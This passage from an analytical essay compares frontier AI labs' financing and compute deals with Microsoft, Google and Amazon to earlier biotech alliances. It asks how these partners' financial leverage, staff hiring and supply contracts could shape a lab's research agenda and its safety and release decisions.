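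Biotech contracts largely support this emphasis on design. Sanofi's stake in Regeneron was similar in size to Gilead's stake in Galapagos, but Regeneron kept Eylea outside its alliance, while Galapagos gave Gilead options on almost everything. The comparison with 1990s biotech is weaker in other ways. One of those firms had more than 100 small collaborations and could lose any one of them without much harm, whereas a frontier lab has a handful of enormous ones. Collaboration also did not stop Roche from buying Genentech or Novartis from buying Chiron.

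Groza's two conditions also concern the market more than the lab. If every cloud company offered non-exclusive deals to every start-up, competition regulators would have little to worry about, but a lab with no cash could still have to do what its largest creditor wanted.

In a 2024 article on ProMarket, a competition policy website, Kirkwood lists six possible harms from partnerships between AI labs and larger companies. The partners might drop a product that competes with the larger company's, slow or redirect research, raise prices together, refuse to supply the larger company's rivals, help it enter new markets by controlling something its competitors need, or hold down the pay of specialised staff. Of these, dropping products, redirecting research and refusing to supply certain customers bear directly on who sets a lab's agenda. Kirkwood knew of no case in which a partner had eliminated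 a lab's product, but added that lost innovation is often hard to detect without internal documents.

Kirkwood's one real example of lost research capacity is Inflection, a lab in which Microsoft had invested. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the lab's chief executive, chief scientist and several senior engineers. Barnett estimates that the deal, which included a licence to Inflection's technology, was worth more than $1 billion, and suggests that Inflection needed the money. Both accounts can be right, because Inflection may have had no better choice and its research team still ended up largely inside Microsoft.

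The protections that biotech firms relied on don't prevent hiring of this kind. A standstill stops a partner from buying shares, and a founder's votes can defeat a takeover bid, but neither stops staff from leaving for a partner that already has a licence to the technology. Microsoft hired Inflection's staff in this way four months after making a similar offer to OpenAI's. The threat works best against a lab whose employees are unhappy with its board, and less well where employees would lose valuable shares by leaving. According to Rijo, Anthropic has a class of employee voting stock that disappears if the holder joins a competitor, but that rule takes away votes and doesn't bar anyone from leaving.

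### Differences between AI labs and the earlier companies

An AI lab needs its supplier to provide computing power every day, even after paying for it, to train new models and serve its customers. By contrast, Septerna had Novo's $195 million in the bank, and Novo could not take it back. A biotech firm whose partner stops paying can often continue more slowly for some months, whereas a lab without computers has nothing to sell. The lesson about dependence therefore applies more strongly to AI labs, and Winstar is a better guide for them than most of the drug deals.

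The need for computing power is also hard to predict. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic was surprised by demand for its coding and office products and scrambled to find capacity. It bought about $5 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says this spending turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a loss. Anthropic paid a high price for capacity at short notice, but it could buy from several companies, which OpenAI could not have done under its 2019 contract.

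Suppliers have also come to depend on the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts that AIStockWire has counted, and OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's. If Oracle cut OpenAI off in a dispute, it would lose its only customer in that count, while Lucent could survive losing Winstar. In this respect the labs are closer to ASML's largest customers, whose orders gave them more influence than their shares did. But while computing power is scarce, a supplier can usually rent an empty data centre to someone else, so the labs' influence depends on the market having enough capacity.

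The labs' cloud partners build rival models. Drug companies sometimes had products that competed with a partner's, as Ciba-Geigy did with ALZA's tablets, but Google and Microsoft compete with the labs in almost everything the labs sell. One lab "continues to feel competitive threat from" its cloud partner, according to a document that the FTC quotes. Research on corporate venture capital is a better guide here than research on biotech, and it suggests that a competitor's money is most dangerous early, when the start-up has little else to rely on. OpenAI took Microsoft's first investment more than three years before it launched ChatGPT.

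A cloud partner with a good model of its own could increase or reduce a lab's freedom to set its agenda. The partner has less need to direct the lab, because it can sell its own model to customers who want something different, but it also has less to lose by letting the lab down. Anthropic has some protection because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with each other, much as ASML's investors Intel, TSMC and Samsung did, and each would object if another took control.

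The labs' bargaining power rose unusually fast. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later, according to Zinner. Regeneron took about eight years after its 2007 deal to become clearly independent of Sanofi. The labs' faster rise makes it less likely that early terms will bind them for good, and OpenAI removed Microsoft's exclusivity within six years of granting it. But bargaining power can also fall quickly. Repligen gave up manufacturing three years after bargaining hard to keep it, and a lab's long-term spending commitments remain in force if its revenue drops.

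The sums are also much larger than in the biotech deals. Rijo puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at $895 billion, about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, although it can cancel some of them. Gilead's deal with Galapagos was worth about $5 billion. Few companies can lend or invest on Anthropic's scale, so a lab that ran out of money would have few other sources of funding. But the labs have also become too expensive for most buyers. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in mid-2026. A takeover by the senior partner, the most common ending in biotech, therefore looks less likely for Anthropic than it was for Genentech, and the founders' votes make it less likely still.

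Anthropic also has a great deal of cash. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In biotech, richer firms tended to keep more control. But if revenue stopped, Anthropic's cash would cover less than four years of its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Safety decisions and the partners' interests

A biotech firm's agenda mostly covers which drugs to develop. A frontier lab also decides whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. A drug company cannot sell a drug without a regulator's approval, even if it controls the firm that invented it. Labs make far more of the equivalent decisions themselves, so a partner that controlled a lab's agenda could have an unsafe model trained further or released, a risk that control of ALZA's agenda did not carry.

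Under these contracts, a safety decision can cost a lab money in several ways. Suppose Anthropic held back a new model for six months. Its revenue might miss the targets in its agreement with Google, which could defer part of its funding. It would still owe minimum payments to three cloud companies. Amazon and Google, which resell Anthropic's models, would have no new Anthropic model to offer their customers. All of this could happen even if no partner gave an instruction or knew why the model was late. With $131 billion in hand, Anthropic could bear such a delay today, but a lab with little cash would find it much harder.

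A partner might also favour caution, because it has its own reputation and customers to protect. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with stakeholders, partly to strengthen collaboration "across safety and security". Anthropic's founders could take more risks than their partners would like, and the partners would find this harder to stop because they have no votes.

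The 2023 dispute over Altman is the clearest case of a partner influencing a major decision at either lab. That decision was about who would run OpenAI, and Microsoft's part in it does not show whether Microsoft has ever changed a decision about a model. The FTC's report does not show this either, because it withholds the subjects on which a cloud company could give its views and contains no record of how the labs made individual release decisions. Contracts are unlikely to show such influence anyway, and nobody has published internal records from the labs like those from Winstar and ALZA.

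Competition between labs may put more pressure on safety decisions than any partner does. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will not slow down its most advanced work unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz is a critic who thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, and a prospectus is written to reassure investors. If this reading is right, Anthropic does not feel free to stop even though its founders hold most of the votes and its partners have almost none.
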